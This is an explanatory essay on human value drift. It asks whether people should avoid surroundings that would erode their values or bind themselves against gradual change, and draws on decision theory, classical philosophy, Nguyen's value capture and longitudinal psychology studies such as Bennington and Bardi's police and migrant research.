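# Avoiding surroundings that would erode one's values, and binding oneself against gradual value change

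## The question and the ideas it rests on

A person's values are what they care about for its own sake and use to rank outcomes. Jobs, friends and reading can change these values. Change that comes from weighing reasons or evidence is persuasion, while change that comes from exposure, habit, incentives or company is erosion. Someone who foresees erosion can stay out of the surroundings that would cause it (avoidance), or can enter them after making it hard to act on the values they expect to acquire there (precommitment). Both strategies raise the same difficulty for decision theory and moral philosophy. The person would probably be content with the change once it had happened, so it is not obvious why their earlier self should decide.

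A modest real case comes from the comments on *Responses to questions on donating to 80k, GWWC, EAA and LYCS* (wdmacaskill, 2012), a November 2012 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. The post answered questions from would-be donors to a group of charities. One commenter, lukeprog, asked what the charities knew about value drift, the gradual and unplanned change of a person's values. He had several times watched people plan a career in environmental law and end up in corporate law, or plan to give away their earnings and then spend the money keeping up with the neighbours. Another commenter, gwillen, had worked at Google and noticed colleagues' values, including those of people gwillen respected, moving towards the organisation's values or towards loyalty to it. Gwillen expected to go the same way, which was "part of the reason" for leaving, along with plenty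 of others.

A commenter, Richard_Kennaway, replied that gwillen may well have been right to go, but that religious people sometimes avoid the company of the non-religious for the same reason. Anyone who admires the first choice and finds the second narrow-minded has to explain how they differ, and believers can also answer "my values are the good ones". Kennaway then asked how one should decide whether to have an experience that one expects will change one. If there are several sets of values, and each looks best by its own standards, how does one choose among them?

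Earlier in the thread, lukeprog had tried to set aside as harmless any changes that come strictly from better information, giving his own loss of religious belief as an example. Kennaway answered that change feels like finding the truth to the person undergoing it, even though it looks like drift from the outside. A good test for telling persuasion from erosion would weaken this objection, but it would not settle Kennaway's larger question. Even a person who is sure that a change would be erosion still has to explain why the values they held beforehand get to judge it.

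The worry goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*. At 401b–d, Socrates is designing the education of the guardians, the soldiers and rulers of an imagined city, and he proposes to supervise painters, weavers and builders as well as poets. He compares young people who grow up among ugly and licentious things to cattle in "a pasturage of poisonous herbs", in Paul Shorey's translation. They graze a bit each day and "little by little and all unawares" build up a mass of evil in their souls. Plato thinks good surroundings work in the same unnoticed way, leading a child to love what is fine before the child can understand why, and to welcome reason when it comes. He therefore accepts forming character without argument, as long as the surroundings form the right character, and he leaves the choice of surroundings to the city's founders.

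In the seventh letter of *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, the person whose values are at risk chooses which surroundings to avoid. Seneca, a Roman Stoic, tells his friend Lucilius to avoid crowds and uses himself as an example: "I never bring back home the same character that I took abroad with me" (trans. Richard Gummere). He had gone to a midday show expecting light entertainment and found unarmoured men killing each other for the spectators. He came home, he writes, greedier and crueller. The change came through pleasure, without anyone arguing for cruelty. Seneca doubts that even Socrates could have resisted a large enough crowd of people unlike him.

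### Preferences, utility and why textbooks hold them still

Kennaway's question is easier to handle with some vocabulary from decision theory, the study of how a person with given aims and beliefs should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferring A to B as, roughly, taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Theorists usually require preferences to be complete, so that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Given these and some further conditions, a utility function can represent the preferences by assigning each outcome a number, with U(A) greater than U(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. The number need not measure pleasure or self-interest, so someone who cares mostly about strangers can have a utility function too.

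People rarely know what their choices will lead to, so the theory weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the act, and the standard advice is to take the act with the highest one. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), give the example of a university application. Suppose the chance of a place is 0.4. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to the applicant, applying and failing is worth −10 because of the wasted effort, and not applying is worth 0. Then:

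EU(apply) = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

EU(not apply) = 0

She should apply. If she learns that her chance is 0.3, the expected utility of applying drops to 6 − 7 = −1 and she should stay at home. Suppose instead that the chance stays at 0.4, but a year among friends who think little of degrees has reduced what a place is worth to her from 20 to 10. The expected utility of applying is then 4 − 6 = −2, and again she should stay at home. Someone who saw only that she didn't apply could not tell whether she had lowered her estimate of her chance or come to value a place less.

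They are different stories all the same. The applicant who learned about her chances still wants what she always wanted. Strohmaier and Messerli would say that only a derived preference has changed, one that rested on other preferences together with beliefs about the world. The applicant with the new friends has undergone a change in a fundamental preference, one that rests on no other preference. Values, in the sense used above, are fundamental preferences, and the utility function over outcomes is their mathematical model. (A fundamental change need not be erosion. Perhaps argument can also bring a person to care about something new for its own sake.)

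Whether gwillen's colleagues had really changed depends partly on what a preference is. Many economists treat talk of preference as shorthand for behaviour: to prefer A to B is never to choose B when A is available. On that view, a change in what people regularly choose is a change in what they prefer. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view and take preferences to be mental states that cause choices. The idea that a person's values can erode makes sense only if values are, similarly, something behind behaviour. John_Maxwell, a commenter on the LessWrong thread, relied on a similar distinction when he suggested that some of lukeprog's examples might involve no change in people's considered preferences. Someone might keep making expensive purchases because friends act impressed, but disown the habit on reflection. Likewise, an employee who praises the company in meetings but thinks otherwise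 at home has changed her behaviour and so far kept her values.

In the textbook calculation, the probabilities may change as evidence comes in, while the utilities stay fixed. This is partly because comparing two options requires a single ranking of outcomes. If choosing one of the options would change that ranking, the formula doesn't specify whether to use the old utilities or the new ones. Economists noticed this gap early. Alfred Marshall stated the law that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction on the condition that no time passes in which the consumer's character or tastes could change. Without that condition, good music would break the law, since the more of it a person hears, the more he is likely to want.

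Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, wanted to do without that condition. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. They argued on methodological grounds that an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste has stopped explaining it, whereas one who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking for hidden changes in prices and incomes. In their account, Marshall's music lover builds up a skill by listening, which they called consumption capital. Each later hour of music then yields more appreciation, though the listener's tastes haven't changed. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use increases the amount needed to produce the same euphoria later, and some people who foresee this will never start.

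That last case is already a kind of avoidance, and it makes sense even if tastes are fixed, like refusing a loan at a ruinous rate. Stigler and Becker even listed close contact with certain persons among the things people call addictive. But gwillen's worry does not fit the model well. Gwillen feared ending up with values incompatible with the ones gwillen held at the time, rather than finding life at Google harder and harder to enjoy. The later employee might have been perfectly happy with the new values. One could perhaps describe that employee as someone with the old tastes and a large stock of corporate capital, but this leaves out the conflict Kennaway was asking about. The 1977 paper does not rule out that conflict. Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. The assumption of fixed tastes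 could help explain cigarette sales and still be a poor guide to choosing an employer.

### Ulysses and three kinds of chooser

The standard example of planning against one's own later wishes comes from Homer. Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) has to sail past the island of the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to add more rope if he begs for release. The Sirens sing that they know all that happened at Troy and everything that happens on earth, and that whoever listens goes home wiser. Ulysses wants to stay and signals to the crew to untie him, but two of them tighten the ropes while the rest row on until the song is out of hearing. A commentator in the Dickinson College Commentaries describes Circe's advice as a way to experience the Sirens' power without penalty.

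Precommitment means acting now to remove options one expects to want later, or to make them harder to choose. The usual example is Ulysses, who removed an option by having himself tied to the mast. Making an option harder to choose is more common in ordinary life, and the LessWrong thread has an example aimed at value drift. Benjamin Todd, writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explained that the charity had people publicly commit to improving the world effectively, reasoning that people like to be consistent and would find it harder to slide back. He added that the charity kept the wording broad to avoid tying anyone to moral beliefs they might have good reason to revise, and that it did not yet know how well the measure worked.

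The crew used avoidance instead. Because they had wax in their ears, they never wanted to stop and needed no ropes, but they also never heard the song.

Decision theorists sort people who face a foreseeable change of preference into three types. A *naive chooser* plans as if later choices will follow present values, like a captain who sails past the Sirens unbound because he intends to keep rowing. A *sophisticated chooser* predicts how the later self will choose and plans around that, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A *resolute chooser* carries out the earlier plan even when preferences have changed, and so would hear the song unbound and keep rowing. Avoidance and precommitment are both policies for sophisticated choosers. A person who could count on being resolute would have less use for either, at least where the danger is a bad action and not the change of values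 itself.

The economist Robert Strotz placed the Ulysses episode at the start of his 1950s model of consumers who depart from their own plans, but the story doesn't cover lasting changes in a person's values. Ulysses' longing passes when the music stops, and nothing in Homer suggests that he resented the ropes afterwards. If Gwillen's drift had run its course, the result would have been a loyal employee who saw nothing to be rescued from.

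### Rational to avoid, rational to bind, admirable to do either

It is easy to run together three questions about gwillen and the believer, and they can have different answers.

The question is whether it is rational to avoid surroundings that would erode one's values. The traditional view that Stigler and Becker describe takes a person's desires as given, so one can properly criticise him only for satisfying them inefficiently. By that standard, a loan shark who turns down dinner with kind people for fear of going soft may be choosing very well, though he gives up the dinner and whatever he might have learned at it.

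Binding oneself has different drawbacks from avoidance. It can let a person keep what avoidance would give up. Ulysses, tied to the mast, still heard the Sirens' song, and an employee who could bind her later self might keep her salary. But the commitment has to hold against a later self who will want to undo it, and it holds just as firmly if the earlier self was wrong. So one person might sensibly refuse a job because no promise she could make would survive it, while another who needs the work might sensibly take it and make the strongest promise she can.

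Whether either course is morally admirable depends on more than its fit with the chooser's aims, as the loan shark shows. Seneca addresses this at the start of his eighth letter, where he imagines Lucilius objecting that the Stoics tell a man to die in the midst of active work, yet Seneca tells him to shun the throng. Seneca replies that he has locked his door to help more people, by writing for later generations. He defends withdrawal by its benefit to others, not by its effect on his own character. Not everyone who withdraws can offer this defence. Gwillen's departure from Google may have kept one person's values intact, but the colleagues whose values were drifting were still there.

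## How erosion differs from persuasion

If Kennaway is right that drift feels like finding the truth, the distinction between erosion and persuasion has to depend on how the change came about and what keeps it in place, not on how it feels.

A comment on Toon Alfrink's *against value drift*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, makes a good test case. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others. The commenter worried that living in the San Francisco Bay Area was making them care less about extreme disparities of wealth. They saw these so often that they could hardly feel "the same flare of frustration" as before. They mentioned no new argument in favour of inequality, and wrote that the change felt like gradual adaptation "rather than a thoughtful shifting of my beliefs".

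Persuasion and erosion can both change a person's values, but a change counts as persuasion only if the person would return to their old values on finding that the reasons or evidence were bad. Neither definition limits what the old and new values can be, so the same change could happen either way. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), part of a series on how values change, describes a woman called Anna who ate meat until her view of the moral standing of animals changed. Someone who knew only her values at twenty and at thirty could not tell whether she had changed her view by reading philosophers or by sharing a flat with vegetarians until eating animals came to seem faintly shameful.

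Erosion therefore need not be for the worse, although the word suggests loss. The two definitions also don't cover every change in values, since a head injury can change what someone cares about through neither reasons nor habit. Most real changes involve both persuasion and erosion. Anna's flatmates, for example, presumably also gave her reasons in conversation.

A person's values can also change in priority without any being gained or lost. Marisa, who interviewed eighteen effective altruists for an undergraduate thesis, distinguishes these two kinds of change. The Bay Area commenter still thought that inequality mattered but feared that they were starting to care about it less. In the model, this is a decrease in one of the weights in U.

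### Changed behaviour, unchanged values

Several things look like erosion to an observer but aren't. The easiest to distinguish is new information, as with the university applicant who learned that her chances were poor. In Ammann's example, someone wants a yellow box only as long as she thinks there are chocolates in it.

A sceptic can try to explain every apparent change in values as the discovery of a new means to something the person already valued. Ammann considers Garry, who set out to value poetry and succeeded. The sceptic could say that Garry has only ever valued pleasure and has now discovered that poems give it to him. Stigler and Becker would probably say something similar. One test is whether Garry would swap his poems for a pill that gave him the same pleasure. If he would, he values poetry only for the pleasure. If he would refuse, he now values poetry for its own sake, which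 is a new value.

Weakness of will differs from both erosion and persuasion, because a weak-willed person acts against values that she still holds. Marisa gives the example of someone who lives frugally to give more to charity, and whose best friends then invite her on an expensive trip. If she goes and later wishes she had given the money away, her values have not changed, but they have if she no longer sees the point of frugality after several such trips. Weakness of will can lead to erosion. Marisa cites research suggesting that what people do shapes what they think they care about, so a student who volunteers only to meet a community service requirement may come to believe in the cause.

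Alfrink warned against confusing changed values with changed incentives. He argued that most people who leave effective altruism have undergone "incentive drift": they want the same things as before, but their new circumstances reward something other than altruism. *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024) describes a case that involves both kinds of change, drawn from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the US News and World Report law school rankings. Before the rankings, American law schools pursued different missions. Some trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby. Once the rankings existed, a school that kept an unusual mission usually fell in rank and lost donations and applications, so most schools conformed. Nguyen points out that the administrators may have kept their values and only faced perverse incentives. Some students chose by rank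 because employers look at it, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about rank directly. If the rankings disappeared, a dean who still valued the old mission might gladly return to it, while many students would no longer know which school was best.

How much incentive drift explains depends on what one counts as an incentive. The United Nations publishes a Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and its makers issued it with a long report on how crude the ranking was. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen summarises, readers largely ignored the report and governments became very keen to move up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on their place. Nguyen takes this to be a real change in what governments valued. Prestige could be called a reward, but if prestige and even the approval of one or two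 friends count as incentives, it becomes hard to name any behaviour that incentives would not explain. One of Alfrink's commenters made this point with Sophie Scholl and Irena Sendler, who defied the Nazis against nearly every incentive. The commenter asked why anyone should invent hidden selfish preferences for such people instead of saying that they cared about others.

Another commenter explained the Bay Area case by incentives, saying that the surroundings had changed and the values were the same but "differently expressed". They argued that a person whose values had really changed would not be worried about it. That would be a good argument if values changed all at once, but erosion is gradual. Someone who has lost a third of her concern for the poor may still care enough to worry about the loss. The original commenter replied differently, asking whether someone who feels that they value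 the welfare of distant people but stops donating still values it as much.

Forcing someone to act against her values seems clearly different from eroding them. A person with a gun to her head may do things she abhors, which Ammann calls "pretend" change. But force can also put someone in surroundings that go on to change her values. Nguyen counts brainwashing as one way people come to have a value they would not have chosen. A conscript may begin by obeying out of fear and end up loving the regiment, and by then removing the threat would make little difference.

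### Three criteria and some hard cases

Three criteria could be used to sort the remaining changes. Withdrawal is whether the person would give up the change if someone refuted the reasons they give for it. Endorsement is whether they would still endorse the change after learning what caused it. Licence is whether the standards they held beforehand permit it. The Bay Area commenter's change seems to fail all three, which makes it a clear example of erosion, but other cases are harder to classify.

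Aesop's fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as his model for adaptive preference formation, which Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, defines as the unconscious altering of preferences in light of the available options. The fox actually changes his belief about how the grapes taste, so a closer human parallel is an employee whose firm passes her over for years and who comes to feel that she never wanted a senior post. Elster argues that such preferences are not autonomous, and Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen raise their own objections, but Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators are willing to disregard such preferences entirely.

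Nguyen calls what happened to the law students value capture. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that presents an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or quantified one. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says "the simplified version takes over". His opening example is a couple, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbit step counters on a long European holiday and kept refusing operas and dinners with a friend because they hadn't yet walked enough.

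The remaining cases are more positive. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz by telling him what she found in it and showing him what to listen for. Many parents find that their child's welfare matters more to them than things they used to live for.

Erosion and persuasion can differ in what happens when the reason for a change is withdrawn. The Bay Area commenter gave no reasons for caring less, so there is nothing to refute. Ten years later, they might defend great fortunes on the grounds that they pay for useful inventions. If an economist refuted that defence and the commenter's anger did not return, the defence was not what had kept the anger away. The fox does have a reason, that the grapes are sour, and a sweet grape would refute it. If he then found another fault with the grapes, and wanted them again only when he could reach them, their supposed sourness was not why he had stopped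 wanting them.

The test of withdrawing a value's reason also fits how Nguyen defines value capture. He doesn't count someone as captured if she uses her step count as a proxy for health, checks every few months whether she feels any better, and is ready to drop the counter if she doesn't. She cares about steps for a reason and would stop caring if the reason no longer held. Nguyen is worried about people who keep walking to raise their count even when it hurts their knees.

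If a value counts as a product of erosion whenever it would survive the refutation of the reasons that led to it, then a parent's love and a taste for jazz can both count. A man who had a child so that somebody would look after him in old age does not stop loving her when he learns that she plans to emigrate. A listener does not stop enjoying jazz when she hears that her friend got its history wrong. Calling these values products of erosion sounds absurd only if erosion means damage. The criterion also misclassifies some values that came from persuasion. Someone who took up a cause twenty years ago because of a book may have forgotten the book and now stick to the cause out of habit and friendship, so refuting the book's argument would no longer change the value.

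Endorsement works best as a test in cases of sour grapes, where people come to scorn what they can't have. Colburn argues that these adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. In his view, this undermines autonomy because it makes the preferences less the person's own decision. If an employee saw that she scorns senior posts because nobody offered her one, her scorn could hardly continue unchanged. She might start wanting a post again, or she might decide, knowing this, that life without one suits her. Philosophers call the second course character planning, and Colburn's account is meant to distinguish it from sour grapes.

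In other cases, people endorse changes to their values too easily. Most new parents will not mind being told that hormones and broken nights have rearranged their priorities. The Bay Area commenter knew the cause and disapproved, but only because the question came early. Fifteen years later, a contented resident might approve of a change with the same cause, saying it was a relief to stop being angry about something they could not alter. Marisa observes that people think their own values are good almost by definition, since their values are whatever they take to be important. So anyone who relies on endorsement alone lets the later self decide, even though the dispute was over whether it should.

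In one of Nguyen's cases, people buy step counters because they know that a visible score will motivate them. They roughly understand and agree to how the device will influence them, yet Nguyen thinks they lose something. He once tried to describe the loss as a violation of autonomy, but dropped that account because he could not reconcile it with the literature on how much even autonomous people get their values from others. He now attributes the loss to the content of the value. A large institution needs metrics that distant officials can record, compare and add up, so the metrics have to be rigid, and a person who adopts one as a value cannot adjust it to fit her own life. Nguyen compares this to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where the person really does consent but has to accept all of the terms or none.

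That leaves licence, which depends heavily on what "earlier standards" means. If it means the person's earlier values, hardly any change will pass, since U will usually favour continuing to live by U. It is more useful to read it as the person's earlier views about good and bad ways to change one's mind. Lukeprog's religious values presumably condemned unbelief, but if he also held, while still a believer, that one should follow the evidence, then his standards licensed the way he changed his mind, even though he didn't foresee the result. The Bay Area commenter, who stated standards of this kind, had no objection to learning more and coming to value different things, but thought some other causes of change were "not exactly epistemically virtuous".

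Learning to love jazz can be a legitimate change of values on this reading. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work towards a value they can't yet fully appreciate. A novice who sits through records that bore her can't give the beauty of the music as her reason, because she doesn't hear it yet. Her reason is what Callard calls proleptic, and rests on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good" (quoted in Ammann). Callard considers the process rational, even though much of the change may come from exposure and company. Nguyen adds that, on her account, it has to start from a desire to become the kind of person who values the thing. So two people could end up with the same love of jazz, one by aspiring to it and the other by marrying someone who plays it, and only the first would have a licence for the change. Couples who want to become people who put a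 child first also have something like a licence, though it is vague if L. A. Paul is right that they can't know beforehand how parenthood will change them.

*Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. The passed-over employee may scorn senior posts at her own firm but still envy her friends' promotions and urge her daughter to aim for the top. Her scorn would then be inconsistent with her other values, which haven't changed. Someone who had deliberately given up caring about rank would not have this inconsistency.

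People who undergo value capture often begin with a change that their existing values justify, then go further than those values support. John and Shelley may well have bought their step counters for their health, but presumably that goal gave them no reason to cancel dinner with a friend. This can be hard for the person to notice. Nguyen describes an academic who would still say he cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each article by its citations and the journal's rank, which Nguyen calls application capture. If asked whether his old standards justify his present values, he would sincerely say yes, because he thinks his values haven't changed. Watching how he decides whether a year has gone well would tell us more than asking him.

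Judging a change by whether the person's earlier standards license it also carries over any faults in those standards. If a member of a sect believes that no argument may shake the faithful, persuading him otherwise counts as unlicensed. The erosion of a trader's values counts as licensed if he has always wanted to become ruthless.

### What exposure can teach

There is a serious case that a change in values without an argument behind it is often not a mistake. People recognise cruelty partly by recoiling from it, and they would be worse judges of it without that reaction. Huckleberry Finn helps an escaped slave out of a sympathy that his principles condemn, and the sympathy is the better guide. Himmler is the usual example of the harm people can do when they follow their principles over such feelings. If intuitions are evidence, then a change in one's intuitions may be a response to evidence.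 A man who loses his dislike of foreigners after working beside some of them for two years may never have heard an argument against it, but he has still learned something, and probably learned it better than he would have from a written argument.

Nguyen relies on a version of this idea himself. He borrows the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of "practical induction", in which people try out a goal, see how life goes under it, and adjust. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the scale of difficulty and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them as delicately as he could, and began to come home restored. He made the switch without being argued into it, using his boredom and dread as information about how well the goal suited him.

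The objection seems right about the climber and the foreign colleagues. It is much weaker for the Bay Area, and a little probability helps to show why. Let H be the hypothesis that inequality matters as much as the commenter used to think, and let E be the fading of their anger. Bayes's theorem gives:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

People get used to most of what they see every day, whether it is terrible or harmless, so the anger would probably have faded whether or not H is true. If the chance of fading is 0.9 in both cases, the ratio in the first bracket is 1, and the fading leaves the odds on H unchanged. For the jazz novice, suppose that after two years of attentive listening, 60% of people come to love music that has merit, and only 20% come to love music that has none. Her coming to love jazz then triples the odds that it has merit. These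 numbers are only illustrative.

The contrast between the two cases does not depend on the exact figures. (Talk of a hypothesis does assume that one can be right or wrong about what matters, if only in the sense of what one would think after full reflection.)

Ammann offers another argument for openness. Human beings have limited minds and start out without a complete picture of the world, so they keep meeting situations towards which they have no evaluative attitude. To function they must sometimes form one, and she argues that doing so is a change of values. She rejects the objection that the attitude was always there in latent form, because for this to be true every time, a person would need to have already had a representation of everything they would ever come to value. The same early attitude can also develop in different directions. A child who finds all violence atrocious may grow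 up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a state with a monopoly of force can keep violence down. If later experience determines which view the child adopts, the early attitude had not already settled it.

This argument is convincing when a person has no relevant value yet, since someone who resolved to acquire values only by argument would often have nothing to argue from. It is less reassuring when an existing value weakens. The Bay Area commenter already had an attitude to inequality, and no new situation called for it to weaken.

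Nguyen thinks it naive to suppose that values come from some inner place without social origin, since people get the seeds of them from parents, teachers, friends and colleagues. Another of Alfrink's commenters remarked that becoming altruistic in the first place could look like value drift to people who still hold one's former values. So someone who guards their present values against erosion is probably guarding, in large part, values they absorbed from earlier surroundings. If having absorbed a value is enough to discredit it, their present values are discredited too.

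Defenders of the distinction do best to treat it as a matter of degree. Changes of value differ in how much they depend on things that bear on whether the new value is worth having. Honest weighing of arguments depends heavily on such things, getting used to a sight depends on them very little, and aspiration and Nguyen's climbing example fall somewhere between. A person can use this difference to judge how much the fact that they now hold a value counts in its favour. Weak dependence does not show that the value is bad, since someone who chose a political party by tossing a coin might have chosen the right one.

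Present values have to meet the same standard, and some can. Nguyen does not object to a value that someone took from their family and then adjusted while living by it, because experience has tested it. A value that a person absorbed at home and never reexamined hasn't been tested this way, and deserves about as much trust as the Bay Area calm.

This partly answers Kennaway. A few more years at Google would probably have made gwillen loyal to the company whether or not it deserved loyalty, so gwillen's later contentment would have been poor evidence that the loyalty was right. The same argument applies equally to a believer whose pleasant evenings among unbelievers slowly make faith seem odd. But if the believer also refuses to hear the unbelievers' arguments, or gwillen refuses to hear the case for Google, they are avoiding persuasion, and distrust of habit does not excuse that.

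## What is known about how surroundings change values

Gwillen left Google partly to avoid the change in values that gwillen expected from more years there. Such avoidance makes sense only if surroundings can change people's values and people can predict roughly how much. Psychologists have collected a fair amount of evidence on whether surroundings change values. There is less evidence on whether people can predict the change, and most of it is discouraging.

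### The Bennington students

The best-known study began in 1935 at Bennington College, a new women's college in Vermont where the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb had just started teaching. The National Academies' biographical memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb* describes the students as "upper crust" and Newcomb as active in mildly radical politics. He measured each class's political attitudes on arrival and again before graduation. Most students came from conservative families, and they grew more liberal during college, whichever year they had entered.

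In a straw poll before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students backed the Republican, Alf Landon. Among third- and fourth-year students, only 15% backed Landon, and about 30% backed the Socialist or the Communist. All the classes voted in the same autumn, so the country's swing towards Roosevelt can't explain the gap. Newcomb also thought that any higher dropout rate among conservative students was unlikely to account for his results.

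It is harder to say whether this was erosion. Students tended to pick less conservative classmates as worthy representatives of the college, so a first-year who wanted to be admired had a motive to move left. But she was also reading and hearing arguments about the Depression, perhaps for the first time. Newcomb's scales measured the change in attitudes but could not separate these two causes.

When Newcomb traced the women in the early 1960s, most were still fairly liberal, and many had married men and made friends who agreed with them. A later team planned to interview about 400 of them by telephone and link the answers to the earlier data (grant abstract, Grantome). *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991), that team's book, reported that the women's attitudes had stayed remarkably stable for half a century. Because the women had also chosen surroundings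 that sustained their new attitudes, this persistence does not by itself show that they had good reasons for the change.

The Bennington students' age may have mattered too. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin used American election surveys that had questioned the same people more than once between 1956 and 1980. The data favoured the idea that people are very changeable in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so straight afterwards, over the idea that they gradually become harder to change throughout life. The changes in eighteen-year-olds at Bennington are therefore a poor guide to how a company will change a forty-year-old, at least in political attitudes.

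### Why people resemble the places they are in

Most evidence that surroundings shape values is weaker than Newcomb's, because it compares people inside a setting with people outside it. Bankers may care more about money than nurses do without banking having changed anyone. People who care about money apply to banks, banks hire those who seem to fit, and those who don't fit leave. The gap that an observer sees is a sum:

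gap now = gap at entry + gap opened by people leaving + change caused by the setting

Only the last term is a reason to avoid a setting. Self-selection produces the first term and much of the second. It is the main confounder in this field because it produces the same pattern that erosion would. To separate self-selection from erosion, researchers have to measure people's values when they arrive and follow the same people afterwards.

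Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues did this for police training, university and emigration in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. They used questionnaires based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, which include benevolence (care for people one is close to), universalism (concern for everyone), power, conformity and self-direction. Respondents rate the importance of many items, and the researchers subtract each person's average rating from their ratings. A score therefore shows how important a value is to someone relative to their other values, much like a weight in U.

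The police study began with 81 trainees in England, 39 of whom answered questions about their values both in their second week and nine months later. In the second week they had done only classroom work, but they already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than a sample of 912 Britons of the same ages. By the ninth month they had worked alongside experienced officers and had to make arrests, but their values had not moved any further toward conformity and power or away from self-direction. Bardi and colleagues calculated that 34 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation. They could easily have missed a smaller shift, such as the small yearly change that someone worried about erosion has in mind.

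The pattern was similar at university. The researchers followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students from the start of their first year to the start of their third. From the beginning, the psychology students cared more about benevolence and universalism, and the business students cared more about power. Neither group changed significantly on these three values. To check whether the first month of lectures had caused the differences, the researchers also questioned 107 applicants who were fairly sure of their subject, 8 to 11 months before they were due to start, and found the same differences.

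The one hint of change within the groups came from the psychology students. Those who were considering a career in management by their third year tended to value power more than they had in their first, and those considering a career that would make lots of money tended to value benevolence less. The data can't show whether the career plans changed the students' values or the other way around.

The clearest change came with emigration. Bardi and colleagues recruited 418 Poles within three months of their arrival in Britain and analysed the 151 who stayed and answered all three surveys over a year and a half. An index of the difference between the migrants' overall values and those of Britons of similar age fell from 0.31 to 0.26 and then to 0.16. The migrants had differed from people in Poland from the start, mostly in ways that made them more like Britons, so selection also contributed to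 the similarity.

The results for individual values are less clear than those for the index. Only two of the ten values changed significantly when tested one at a time. On self-direction, the migrants began close to the British average and ended above it, which the researchers suggest might be overcompensation or a response to having more freedom. On power, they began below the British average and rose towards it. But people in Poland value power more than people in Britain do, so the migrants were also moving back towards the Polish average. Perhaps people who have just emigrated care unusually little about status for a while and then return to normal. Tracking similar Poles who stayed in Poland over the same period would have helped to settle this.

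Bardi and colleagues think the amount of change depends on how much of a person's life the new setting takes over. A police trainee goes home to the same flat and friends, and can pursue independence in his hobbies if he can't at work. A migrant changes job, home, friends, language and television at once. This hypothesis seems plausible and fits the results, but they didn't test it directly, and the three studies also differed in length, sample and country. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), cites Bardi's research when he gives emigration as an example of a choice that people can expect to change their values. The research gives much less support for expecting this of an ordinary job.

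Selection also limits how far the police study applies to people who don't already share an organisation's values. The trainees had little room to move towards police values because they largely held them already. Gwillen, who thought Google's values incompatible with gwillen's own, was in a different position from a recruit who joins an organisation because he admires its values. The researchers suggest studying people whose circumstances change without their choosing it.

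Random assignment comes closest to isolating the effect of surroundings from people's choice of them. In *Empathy or Antipathy?* (2006), Boisjoly and colleagues studied first-year students at a large American state university that had assigned roommates by chance. White students who were assigned a Black roommate were later more likely to support affirmative action. Because the students hadn't chosen these roommates, selection can't explain the difference. But the samples were small, and support for a policy is an attitude rather than a value. Bardi and colleagues expect attitudes to change more easily than values, which are more abstract and more connected to the rest of a person's outlook.

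### How much values move anyway

People's values also change when their surroundings stay the same, and some of what looks like the effect of a job is the effect of getting older. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. Across the ten values measured, the correlation between people's scores averaged 0.69 between the first and second surveys and 0.77 between the second and third. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else.

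The figure of 0.69 exaggerates the change, because questionnaires are imprecise and imprecision lowers correlations. Schwartz has reported reliabilities of between 0.49 and 0.77 for this type of questionnaire. If the reliability was 0.77 on both occasions, then

observed correlation = true correlation × 0.77

and the true correlation was about 0.69 / 0.77 = 0.90. On the other hand, a correlation misses any change that everyone shares. If all 270 people had come to care less about strangers by the same amount, it would still have been 1. For that one needs the averages, and these moved too. Self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism together), conservation and power became more important over the eight years, and achievement became less so.

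Change continues later in life, at a slower pace. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* drew on two German surveys covering more than 25 years and reported that self-transcendence values go on gaining importance with age. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which covered 11 years of a nationally representative panel, likewise reported a shift towards more social values among people who joined before their fifties, after which values seemed to settle. (Following the same people matters here as well. As *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out, a single survey can't tell whether the old differ from the young because they are old or because they grew up in other times.)

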